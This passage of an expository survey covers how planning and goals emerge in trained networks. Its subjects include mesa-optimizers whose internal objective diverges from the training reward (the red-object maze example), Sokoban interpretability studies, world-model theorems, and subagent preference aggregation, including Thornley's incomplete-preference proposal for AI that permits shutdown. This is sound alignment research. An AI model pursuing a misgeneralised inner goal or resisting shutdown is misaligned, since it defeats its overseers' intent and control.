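Here r is a small learning rate. If two parts are in the same state, the connection between them becomes more positive, and if they are in different states, it becomes more negative. Each change increases the utility that both parts get from their current states. These changes also match Hebb's rule, a simple account of learning in the brain often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together". From time to time, a disturbance resets all the states at random but leaves the learned connections unchanged.

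The weak connections between groups make them slightly more likely to agree than to disagree. Suppose two groups agree 55% of the time when the network settles. With r = 0.002, a connection between them grows by 0.0002 per settling on average, so 100 settlings raise it from 0.01 to 0.03. Once the connections between groups exceed about 0.042, 95 of them outweigh the four within a group, and a group that disagrees with all the others switches to match them. Agreement then becomes more common, which strengthens these connections.

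Learning cut the average number of settlings the network needed to first reach a best arrangement from about 1,010 to about 76. It also raised the share of settlings that ended in a best arrangement from 0.08% to 95.8%.

Learning helped the network find a best arrangement for the first time by combining features of different arrangements it had already visited, so memory of good arrangements cannot fully explain the improvement. The improvement also does not come from a change in the standard of success, because Watson and colleagues scored all the arrangements by the original connections.

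The disturbances are essential. *Natural Induction* (Buckley, Lewens and colleagues, 2024) shows this with simulated weights joined by springs that slowly deform under stress. After a network of 15 weights was left in one arbitrary position while its springs deformed, more than 98% of random starts led back to that position, whether or not it was a good one. A network of 300 weights with repeated disturbances did much better. In eight of ten runs, it found a position whose energy, a measure of the remaining stress, was more than three standard deviations below the original average. The springs receive no reward and make no choices, so the effect does not require parts with interests of their own.

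In *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks*, Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025) explain that the method can also settle on the wrong arrangement, depending on the starting connections and the learning rate. They note that it is slower than the best specialised programs and has weaker guarantees of finding the optimum.

These changes also cannot reinforce the best arrangement if it is unstable. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players do better if they cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other, so cooperation does not last long enough for the connections to strengthen it. Watson and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by assuming that each connection equally affects the two parts it joins.

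It is debatable whether such a network has a goal. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, proposes measuring the agency of a whole by how well its organisation resolves tensions among its parts. After learning, a network may pass through worse arrangements on the way to a better one, which Watson compares to delayed gratification. Watson accepts that the answer depends on how an observer defines the parts and their goals.

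In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) distinguish whether something is a candidate for goal-directedness from whether a goal-directed explanation of it is useful. By the standard of reliable outcomes, the trained network of 20 groups can reasonably be said to have a goal, because it reaches a best arrangement from almost any starting point. The same can't be said of the network before training, even though its parts follow the same rule for choosing their states.

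### How each link can fail

The four methods connect the parts to the whole in different ways, and each connection has its own weakness.

| Method | What the parts improve | Link to the whole | How the link can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic learning | The critic reduces its prediction error, and the actor raises the predicted reward | Prediction | The critic stays wrong about actions that the actor does not try |
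| Auction-based learning | Each component raises its own profit | Payment | Bids stop matching what the states are worth |
| Expert iteration | The network copies the search, and the search looks for moves that win in simulation | Imitation | The search misses good moves or simulates the wrong rules |
| Watson's model | Each part reduces its own tension | Changed connections | The network learns a poor arrangement before it has visited enough others |

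A part can score well on its own measure even when it fails to serve the whole system. The critic that never encounters action B makes almost no errors, and the component that bids 100 makes a profit. A network can also copy a bad search accurately. To detect such failures, a designer has to measure the whole system's performance, as was done in AlphaGo Zero's training by playing new versions against old ones.

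A link that worked during training may also be missing when conditions change later. If B becomes worthless after the actor-critic pair has learned to choose it, the pair has to try B several more times before it switches, as the model-free learner did with the lever. If learning has stopped, the actor keeps choosing B indefinitely.

A trained game network without search has the same problem if the rules for winning change. With search, the program can simulate games under the new rules immediately, but the network will still steer the search toward moves that were good under the old rules.

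## How planning arises inside trained networks

Some networks develop a planner during training, whereas AlphaGo Zero and the Hex player had one built in. Training changes a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into actions, in small steps that tend to raise its reward. This process doesn't specify whether the result should be heuristics, a planner or a mixture.

### A conjectured path from reflexes to planning

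Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, has suggested how a planner could grow out of heuristics in a network that learns to play platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through levels full of obstacles. Ruthenis presents this account as speculation and expects its details to be wrong.

| Stage | What the network can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reflexes | Respond to familiar situations | Jump when a projectile approaches |
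| Adjustable rules | Change its rules by a known quantity | Check how high the character can jump in this level and time each jump to match |
| Inner loop | Revise its rules in ways that training did not fix in advance | Find new ways to move in a level where every jump also fires a shot |
| World model | Test a revision without acting on it | Predict that a jump beside a vase would break the vase |
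| Planning | Compare sequences of actions in its present surroundings | Find a route that avoids both the vases and the enemies |
| Dominance | Let the planner override most of the old rules | Enter unfamiliar areas where the reflexes fail |

The argument depends most on the third stage. If 20 features of a level can each be on or off, there are more than a million combinations, too many for each to have its own rule. Ruthenis argues that the network must then revise its rules while it plays, and that it needs its own standard of success to tell good revisions from bad ones.

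The case for such an inner standard is stronger in games with difficult trade-offs than in games that merely have many combinations. A network could cover all the combinations with 20 rules that each block one kind of harmful action, such as shooting near a vase. If jumping also fires a shot, the rule against shooting near a vase blocks jumping there too. These rules fail when every option does some harm, for example when the character can escape an enemy only by breaking a vase. The network then has to weigh one harm against another, and a set of such weights is already a rough measure of success.

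There is a plausible reason for the fourth stage, since a failed experiment can end the game. But training proceeds in small steps, so an unfinished world model has to be useful too. Ruthenis addresses this in *Value Formation*, a later and fuller account. One heuristic may encode what cats look like and another what mice look like. Pooling this information improves the predictions of both, because a cat's presence affects how likely a mouse is to be nearby.

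In the last stage, the planner becomes dominant because it leads the system into situations where the old rules fail. Suppose the rules succeed in 95% of familiar situations and 20% of new ones, while the planner succeeds in 85% of both. The planner does better overall once more than about 13% of situations are new, and its advantage grows as it leads the system into more of them. But a system that uses the rules in familiar situations and the planner in new ones would do better than the planner alone, succeeding 90% of the time rather than 85% if half of all situations are new. The planner would take over completely only if the system could not distinguish new situations from familiar ones, or if keeping both controllers required too many resources.

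Control can also shift from planning to heuristics. Rats often plan first and form habits later, and the Hex player's network learned its heuristics by imitating a search.

### What the planner inherits from the rules

*Value Formation* also discusses what goal the new planner would have. Training could aim the planner directly at the reward, but that would cut out heuristics that already work and that contain knowledge missing from the world model. Ruthenis therefore expects the heuristics to steer the planner at first. They could choose its problems, bias its search or override its answers, much as fear stops a person from considering certain plans. Later, the planner would observe when each heuristic becomes active, infer what it tends to achieve, and pursue that result more flexibly.

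On this account, the planner inherits many local goals. A chess heuristic, for example, serves the goal of winning at chess, whatever the system's reason for playing. Ruthenis expects these goals to merge eventually, because conflicts between them waste effort and consulting a long list of goals before each decision takes time. The pressure to merge would be weak for goals that rarely conflict. A system that plays chess on some days and cooks on others loses little by keeping those goals separate.

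While the planner and the older rules coexist, they can lead to different actions. The essayist Scott Alexander predicts in *Willpower, Human and Machine* that AI systems may then show weakness of will, as people do. A new planner would be worse than the older rules at most tasks, so training would at first favour the rules. More training should increasingly favour the planner, but training may end while the rules still control behaviour in some situations. The prediction assumes that planners develop in roughly the way Ruthenis describes.

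People may be a poor example of this development, because they could acquire much of their planning from others. Someone who orders a cake a week before a party may be following a custom rather than predicting the results of several options. Many students start choosing a university because everyone around them does. Such behaviour is hard to learn by trial and error because the reward comes long after the action, but a culture can pass on routines that worked for earlier generations.

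This may explain much of long-range human planning, but it cannot be the origin of all planning. Rats stop pressing a lever for food they have come to dislike, though nobody taught them to. People can also often complete an unfamiliar task on the first try after hearing it described, which customs do not easily explain.

### Learned optimization

Ruthenis's story builds on an idea from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A training process is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. If the network it produces also runs a search, they call that network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

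This definition concerns the mechanism, not the result. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that. Likewise, a network can earn a high reward through heuristics alone. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that the term "mesa-optimizer" applies to the whole network when it carries out a search, so a mesa-optimizer need not be a separate agent inside the network.

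The mesa-objective can differ from the reward used in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a network that earns 1 point for reaching a door in a maze, where all the doors in training are red. A planner that looks for doors and a planner that looks for red things earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either one. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second planner would skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

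A network that goes to the red objects may not be planning, because a reflex that turns towards anything red would produce the same mistake in an open maze. One way to distinguish a planner from a reflex is to put a wall in front of the red object, so that the network can only reach the object by first moving away from it.

Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution. Plants mostly follow heuristics that evolution selected, while people can make plans that evolution never encountered, such as choosing not to have children. They present this as a loose analogy that would fail under close examination. They also assume that an internal search usually leads to a coherent objective, but acknowledge that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

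### Separable goals and tangled heuristics

The objective that guides a search may or may not be a separate part of the system. Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, describes a "clean" system as one with a slot for the goal and an engine that pursues whatever the slot contains, so changing the goal would redirect the whole engine. In a "messy" system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

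Carlsmith illustrates the difference with two equally capable applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves animals and wants the wages for an animal charity, while the other enjoys the work. If people were clean systems, both could do the job equally well. But the animal lover would probably handle the animals less efficiently and be distracted by distress, because compassion affects how people notice and act as well as what they want. Changing the goal of such a system also means changing many of its skills and reactions.

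Carlsmith argues that training favours flexible planning when a system has to cope with many environments, and heuristics when it has to act quickly in only a few, which agrees with the time-cost rule for arbitration. A bond trader with good rules of thumb may outperform one who reasons through every trade, although the same rules could fail in cryptocurrency markets. Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to remain messy to some degree.

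Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is a detailed version of the messy picture. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences that affect decisions in particular contexts. Rewards form these influences, called "shards". For example, a friend's smile may reward a person for telling a joke, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it and makes similar thoughts more likely around friends. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same idea to networks trained by reinforcement learning.

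Shards can coexist with a planner. A child might have one shard for juice and another for friendship. Both may make the child more likely to choose a plan to share juice with a friend, while the juice shard makes the child less likely to choose a plan to give it all away. The child might plan well without having a single goal that all the plans serve.

Shard theory becomes hard to test if anything that affects a decision counts as a shard. A useful version would need a method for finding a shard inside a network and a prediction of what happens when a researcher removes it. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar difficulty with his own distinction, because even a clean planner consists of small computations that have no goal of their own.

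### A planner in a box-pushing network

Researchers have found some of these small computations in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network of a type that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network learned from 250 million moves on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. Its training was model-free, so the designers supplied neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. It has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square, and runs through them three times before each move.

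Bush and colleagues would count this network as a planner only if it formed plans and evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and if those plans influenced its actions. To look for plans, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. One kind of probe predicted the direction in which the network would next push a box off a given square, or "never" if it would not. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square.

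Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square and had 160 adjustable weights, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. The probes were still far more accurate than similar probes that were given the board directly. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for all the squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues next tested whether changing the plans changed the network's behavior. They designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally chose the short route. They then altered its internal activity by adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for a suitable direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success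 only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table compares patterns from trained probes with random patterns of similar size.

| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

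Results from the random patterns varied widely, so the smaller differences in the table are less convincing than the largest ones. Still, merely pushing the network towards a different next move would not easily explain why it completed the whole detour. The plans the probes read from the network also changed.

The network's plans improved when it had more time to compute. When Bush and colleagues made it wait for five moves at the start of a level, it ran 15 more rounds of computation, and the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate. They also tested versions of the network saved during the first 50 million moves of training. Versions with clearer internal plans tended to solve more additional levels when given time to wait. Plan clarity and the benefit from waiting could both have increased simply because training was progressing, so this correlation is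 weaker evidence than the interventions.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from individual examples. In one level, it formed a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route turned out to be blocked. In others, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

The network's design probably made planning easier to learn. Its internal grid matches the board, and the network repeats the same operations at every square, which suits a search that spreads from one square to the next. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

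### A search made of local rules

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar network had plans that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, this network sometimes walked in circles. Circling gave it more rounds of computation for planning before it had to make an irreversible move, and training rewarded this habit.

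A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of how the search works. The study divided the network's activity into 96 channels, each with one value per square, and identified 59 "path channels" that store planned movements. For example, a high value in a channel for "right" means that a box on that square will later move right.

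The search combines a few local operations:

1. The network marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. Each round of computation extends these marks to neighbouring squares. Straight extensions are stronger than turns, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
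4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The second operation contains part of a world model, because the weights encode which square a move leads to. Each operation is a simple rule about neighbouring squares, much like a heuristic, and none predicts how the whole puzzle will end. Together, though, they form, compare and discard routes before the player moves.

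Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. When they cut the connections through which two directions compete, both routes stayed active in a level with two equally good ones. When they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as large, the network solved a 40-by-40 board after training on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately.

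The network's preference for short routes shows how a network can have a goal that no part of it represents. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, so shorter solutions scored higher, but the path channels do not record a route's length. The network chooses a short route because its two ends meet sooner and it can then suppress the alternatives. If each end grows by one square per round, a route of 6 squares is complete after 3 rounds and a route of 10 squares after 5. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two routes.

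They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, a kind of system Hubinger and colleagues described before any clear example existed. The network searches through routes, and its path values serve as a rough value function. It is less certain that the network meets the full definition, which requires an objective represented inside the system, because its preference for short routes exists only in the timing of the search. In Carlsmith's terms, the network has a working engine but no clean slot that holds its whole goal.

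The results support some of Ruthenis's stages and cast doubt on others. Training produced a partial world model and a planner, and the planner controls much of the network's behaviour. But the rules of Sokoban never change, so a planner can evidently arise without the changing rules that drive the middle stages of his account. A wide variety of boards and the danger of irreversible mistakes were apparently enough. Neither study shows an inner loop that revises the network's rules.

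### Plans and narrow rules in language models

The same methods are harder to apply to language models, which are much larger and have no board on which researchers could draw a plan. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers to certain prompts, and found evidence that it sometimes planned ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations hold only for the prompt studied, whereas their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to every board. Evidence of planning in one answer therefore does not show how often the model plans or whether it always plans the same way.

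Other abilities of language models seem to depend on heuristics. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that some models do arithmetic with many narrow rules rather than one general procedure. Together, such rules can be accurate. For example, a model can add 36 and 57 if one rule places the answer in the nineties and another gives its last digit as 3.

These findings are compatible, since a model may plan in one task and use narrow rules in another. But correct answers are weak evidence of which method a model is using, because a model with enough narrow rules can answer most ordinary questions correctly. Its answers differ from those of a model with a general procedure mainly in cases that its rules do not cover.

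### Why capable agents must contain a world model

The Sokoban studies examined the internals of particular networks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve enough different goals must contain a model of its environment, whatever its internal design.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that at least two actions are available. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. Finally, it assumes that the agent receives a goal and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action.

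Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 90% as often as a perfect agent.

The proof shows how to recover the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 30% of attempts, and the agent will make 10 attempts. Before it starts, an experimenter has it choose between a red button and a blue one. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most twice. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than twice. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, so a perfect agent presses blue. If the experimenter raises the limit to three openings, the chance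 rises to 65% and the agent presses red. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens on about 3 in 10 attempts. Longer sequences of attempts give a more precise estimate, and the experimenter can repeat the procedure for every action in every state.

An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly wrong point, which makes the estimate less accurate. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

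√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. For the door, with P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.02 for goals of depth 1,001. An agent that is competent at long tasks must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment.

The result does not extend to agents that need to succeed only at the next step. To open a door now, such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices, even if perfect, reveal nothing definite about the probabilities.

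They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents violated the theorem's assumptions because they failed completely at some goals at every depth. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random. The extended theorem requires these agents to succeed more than half as often as a perfect agent. Otherwise, an agent could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin, which always gives at least half the best chance of success and reveals nothing about the door.

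Cifuentes also dropped the assumption that the agent can see the true state of the environment. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It can wander at random until it reaches the right states, so it only has to know which button offers the better bet. This works because the goals concern the true states and there is no time limit. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need a model of the underlying world. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay could also make the result false.

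In these theorems, an agent "contains" a model in the weak sense that an outside procedure can work out the model from the agent's choices. The agent need not consult a model when it chooses. An enormous table that lists a good action for every goal and history would contain a model in this sense, but it would be neither a planner nor a mesa-optimizer, because it makes no predictions and does no searching. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that the meaning of "world model" remains ambiguous and that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing one.

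*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes John Wentworth's proposal to prove a stronger theorem: a system that steers distant parts of the world into a narrow range of states very probably contains both a world model and a search process. Richens and colleagues show that a model is present, in their weaker sense, but not that a search process is. Practical limits make a pure table unlikely, since the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth, but they do not rule out a compact set of heuristics.

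An agent can have both a model and a search procedure without having a unified goal. In the theorem, the agent receives each goal from outside, and a competent agent can use the same model of its environment to steer towards a state under one goal and away from it under another. The theorem does not establish what the agent would do without an instruction, or whether all its parts would use the model to pursue the same goal.

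A planner that looks for doors and a planner that looks for red things could use the same map of the maze. A researcher who recovered this map from a network would know where every move leads, but not which planner the network contained.

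## Parts that want different things

Suppose a network contains two planners, one that looks for doors and one that looks for red things. Both favour the same moves in a maze with red doors, but when the doors are blue they favour different moves, and the network's behaviour depends on how it resolves the conflict. One way to study this is to model each planner as a subagent, a part with its own preferences, and ask when a group of subagents behaves like a single agent.

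Decision theorists usually treat a single agent as maximising a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares expected utilities, which are averages of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by probability.

### A committee with vetoes

People often argue that we should expect capable systems to have a utility function because others could exploit them if they did not. Suppose a system would pay a cent to swap A for B, another cent to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. A trader could repeat these swaps indefinitely, collecting three cents per cycle.

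Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, points out that a system can avoid such cycles without having a utility function. Imagine a committee of two that shares a pizza and changes it only if neither member objects. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both, but it will never swap one topping for the other. No trader can lead it through a series of swaps back to the same pizza with less money, because every swap it accepts leaves both members at least as well off as before.

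The committee keeps whichever topping it has, even if offered a small bribe to switch. An indifferent agent would take the bribe, so the committee is not indifferent between the two toppings. Economists call such preferences incomplete. Wentworth shows that a committee with vetoes can reproduce any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options.

The committee's choices also depend on its history. If it starts with plain cheese, it ends up with whichever topping it is offered first, mushroom or pepperoni. According to Wentworth, markets behave similarly because the trades a market accepts depend on which traders currently hold the wealth. He hypothesises that people, too, may resemble committees more than single maximisers.

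### Trading away the vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a committee with vetoes does waste opportunities, and that its members therefore have a reason to turn it into a utility maximiser. Their example has two subagents, David and John, who share a pizza and value the toppings differently:

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
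|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both accept a swap from mushroom to pepperoni, since each gains 1. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy because he would lose 1, though David would gain 2. David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni because he would lose 1, though John would gain 2. The reverse of each vetoed swap also fails, because the person who would have gained 2 would instead lose 2.

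No utility function fits this pattern. If the toppings in each blocked pair were equally good, mushroom would be as good as anchovy, and anchovy as good as pepperoni. Mushroom would then be as good as pepperoni, but the committee prefers pepperoni.

Together, the two blocked swaps would replace mushroom with pepperoni, which both David and John want. They could therefore agree in advance that each will sometimes give up a veto. A simplified case shows why the agreement may have to involve chance. Suppose they share a pizza on 80 evenings. It starts as mushroom on 40 evenings and as anchovy on the other 40. Each evening they get one offer to swap it, for pepperoni three times out of four and for anchovy otherwise.

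| Arrangement | Evenings ending in mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 10 | 30 | 40 | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| Both always give up their vetoes | 0 | 60 | 20 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Randomised contract | 0 | 40 | 40 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

If both always give up their vetoes, David loses, because pepperoni is offered so often that it replaces much of the anchovy. Under the randomised contract, which they sign before they see the evening's pizza, John always allows the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David allows the swap from anchovy to pepperoni at random, a third of the time. On average, 10 evenings move from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. This leaves anchovy at 40 evenings, with 10 fewer mushroom evenings and 10 more pepperoni evenings, and both members gain 0.125.

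When the draw removes David's veto, the committee has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. When the veto remains, the committee still refuses to swap anchovy and pepperoni in either direction, but it now prefers both to mushroom. A utility function can represent this by assigning anchovy and pepperoni the same utility.

Wentworth and Lorell extend the argument to any system that prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. They argue that a randomised contract can then shift probability from the worse of the two ranked options to the better one without changing the probability of the third. If no such trio exists, the options fall into groups that the system can rank, so the remaining gaps in its preferences are harmless. A committee that keeps signing beneficial contracts should therefore end up with preferences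 that fit one utility function.

This gives a more exact reason to expect, as Ruthenis does, that conflicting goals inside a network will merge. But the heuristics in a network have no way to make a contract with each other, so something else, such as training, would have to find the improvement and build it in.

### Avoiding the waste without completing the preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that let people shut them down, so whether such preferences last matters to his proposal. He replied that the waste in the pizza example comes from the committee's decision rule, not from the gaps in its preferences. The committee rejects any swap that makes a member worse off at that moment, even if a better swap will follow.

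Thornley suggests another rule: never follow a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. Suppose the committee has mushroom and knows it can swap to anchovy and then to pepperoni. Keeping mushroom gives David 1 and John 2, while swapping through to pepperoni gives them 2 and 3, so the rule forbids keeping mushroom. The committee accepts anchovy and may then keep it or take pepperoni, since neither is better for both members, so it avoids the waste without ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

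Wentworth objected that real systems rarely know which offers will come. Thornley answered that the rule can compare chances. If a later offer of pepperoni has probability q, a plan to accept anchovy and then take pepperoni if possible gives John an expected utility of

3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Mushroom gives John 2, so when q is above one half, the plan is better for both members and the rule forbids keeping mushroom. When q is below one half, the rule allows either choice. If the system doesn't know that pepperoni might come, it won't notice that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

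Thornley's rule suits a single system with several standards better than a group of independent members. In the first case, where pepperoni is certain to be available, the committee may still stop at anchovy, which leaves John with 1 instead of 2. If John could refuse, he would want a promise that the committee will go on to pepperoni, and that promise would be a contract.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result. Under Petersen's rule, a system may pick any plan it currently finds acceptable, unless another such plan has strictly beaten it at an earlier point. A system that follows this rule never carries out a plan when one it preferred was available, even under uncertainty, and it never has to choose something it disprefers.

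Petersen and Wentworth disagree about whether such a system still has incomplete preferences once it has chosen. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. It picks one arbitrarily and starts walking, and an observer can then predict where it will go. Petersen argues that this predictability doesn't reveal a preference, because both plans were acceptable at the start. Wentworth replies that the mule now behaves exactly as if it had complete preferences, and that for some purposes, such as shutting down an AI system, behaviour after the choice is what matters.

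Repeated trials could show whether a mule's preferences between hay and water are complete. A mule with a fixed ranking would go to the same place every morning. An indifferent mule would go to either, but a handful of extra hay would make it choose the hay. A mule with incomplete preferences could still sometimes choose the water with the extra hay there.

Discovering options that it did not know about when it made earlier choices can also narrow a system's later choices. Petersen proves that this narrowing has a limit. If the options fall into several classes and options in different classes can't be compared, the choice between the best options of different classes stays open however many decisions the system makes. Petersen does not cover the case where the system is unaware of some options and also faces chance events.

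### How contracts can fail

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several gaps in their argument. The members in their example judge each swap only by its immediate effect, yet they sign a contract for the sake of later swaps. This combination makes sense if a designer, evolution or training sets the preferences in advance, but it is odd for subagents that negotiate for themselves.

Far-sighted members pose a different problem because their valuations can change. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizza in exchange for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth having even to someone who dislikes it. The pizza loses this trading value as the time left to trade runs out. The contract would then need to specify what to do in each situation and at each time, rather than just a fixed ranking.

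Different beliefs can rule out a deal. Suppose David expects 90% of offers to be for pepperoni, while John expects only 50%. If John always gives up his veto, David will agree to give up his own at most 22% of the time, but John will insist that David do so at least 50% of the time, so no contract of this kind satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell note that different beliefs also make bets and insurance possible, which might still allow an agreement.

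Even members with the same beliefs may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. In the 80-evening example, both members gain if David gives up his veto with a probability between one sixth and two thirds. David wants a low probability within that range, and John a high one. If each holds out for the best terms, they may reach no agreement and keep their vetoes. Payments can also settle such conflicts, as in the auctions between components, but they require a currency that every member values.

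### Adding up the members' utilities

The contract argument gives a reason to expect a utility function but does not say which one. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, it must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives a compact version. It applies to lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a set of alternatives, and makes three assumptions:

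1. Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This condition is called Pareto indifference.

The group's utility function must then have the form

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x) + c

where Uᵢ is the utility function of member i, wᵢ is that member's weight, and c is a constant.

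The third assumption means that the group's utility can depend only on the members' expected utilities. A fifty-fifty lottery between two outcomes gives each member the average of that member's utilities for the two outcomes, and it must do the same for the group. A weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant meets this requirement for all lotteries, but a rule such as multiplying them does not.

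Pareto indifference alone allows zero or negative weights. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, notes that stronger conditions rule these out. If the group must agree whenever all members find one lottery at least as good as another, no weight can be negative. If the group must also strictly prefer that lottery whenever at least one member does, every weight must be positive.

With equal weights, mushroom scores 3 (1 from David and 2 from John), anchovy scores 4 and pepperoni scores 5. If David's weight is more than twice John's, anchovy moves above pepperoni. If John's weight is more than twice David's, anchovy drops below mushroom. Pepperoni ranks above mushroom for any positive weights, because both members prefer it. Neither the theorem nor the members' choices determine the weights. Multiplying all of David's utilities by 10 would not change his own choices, but it would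 change the weighted sum unless the group divided his weight by 10.

The theorem also assumes that the group maximises expected utility, so it cannot show that a set of conflicting parts will come to do so. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, allow both the members and the group to have incomplete preferences, representing each member by a set of utility functions and the group by a set of ways to combine them. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, likewise obtain weighted sums when some members reserve judgment. The theorem also holds approximately when the group departs slightly from the Pareto conditions. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if the departure is at most a given positive amount, the group's utility function stays within half that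 amount of a weighted sum.

### When the members' beliefs differ

Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. But subagents that learned from different experiences may expect different results from the same action. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1993) extends the question to groups whose members have their own probabilities. If the members' beliefs or utilities are diverse enough, either the Pareto conditions lead to some form of dictatorship or no group preference can satisfy them.

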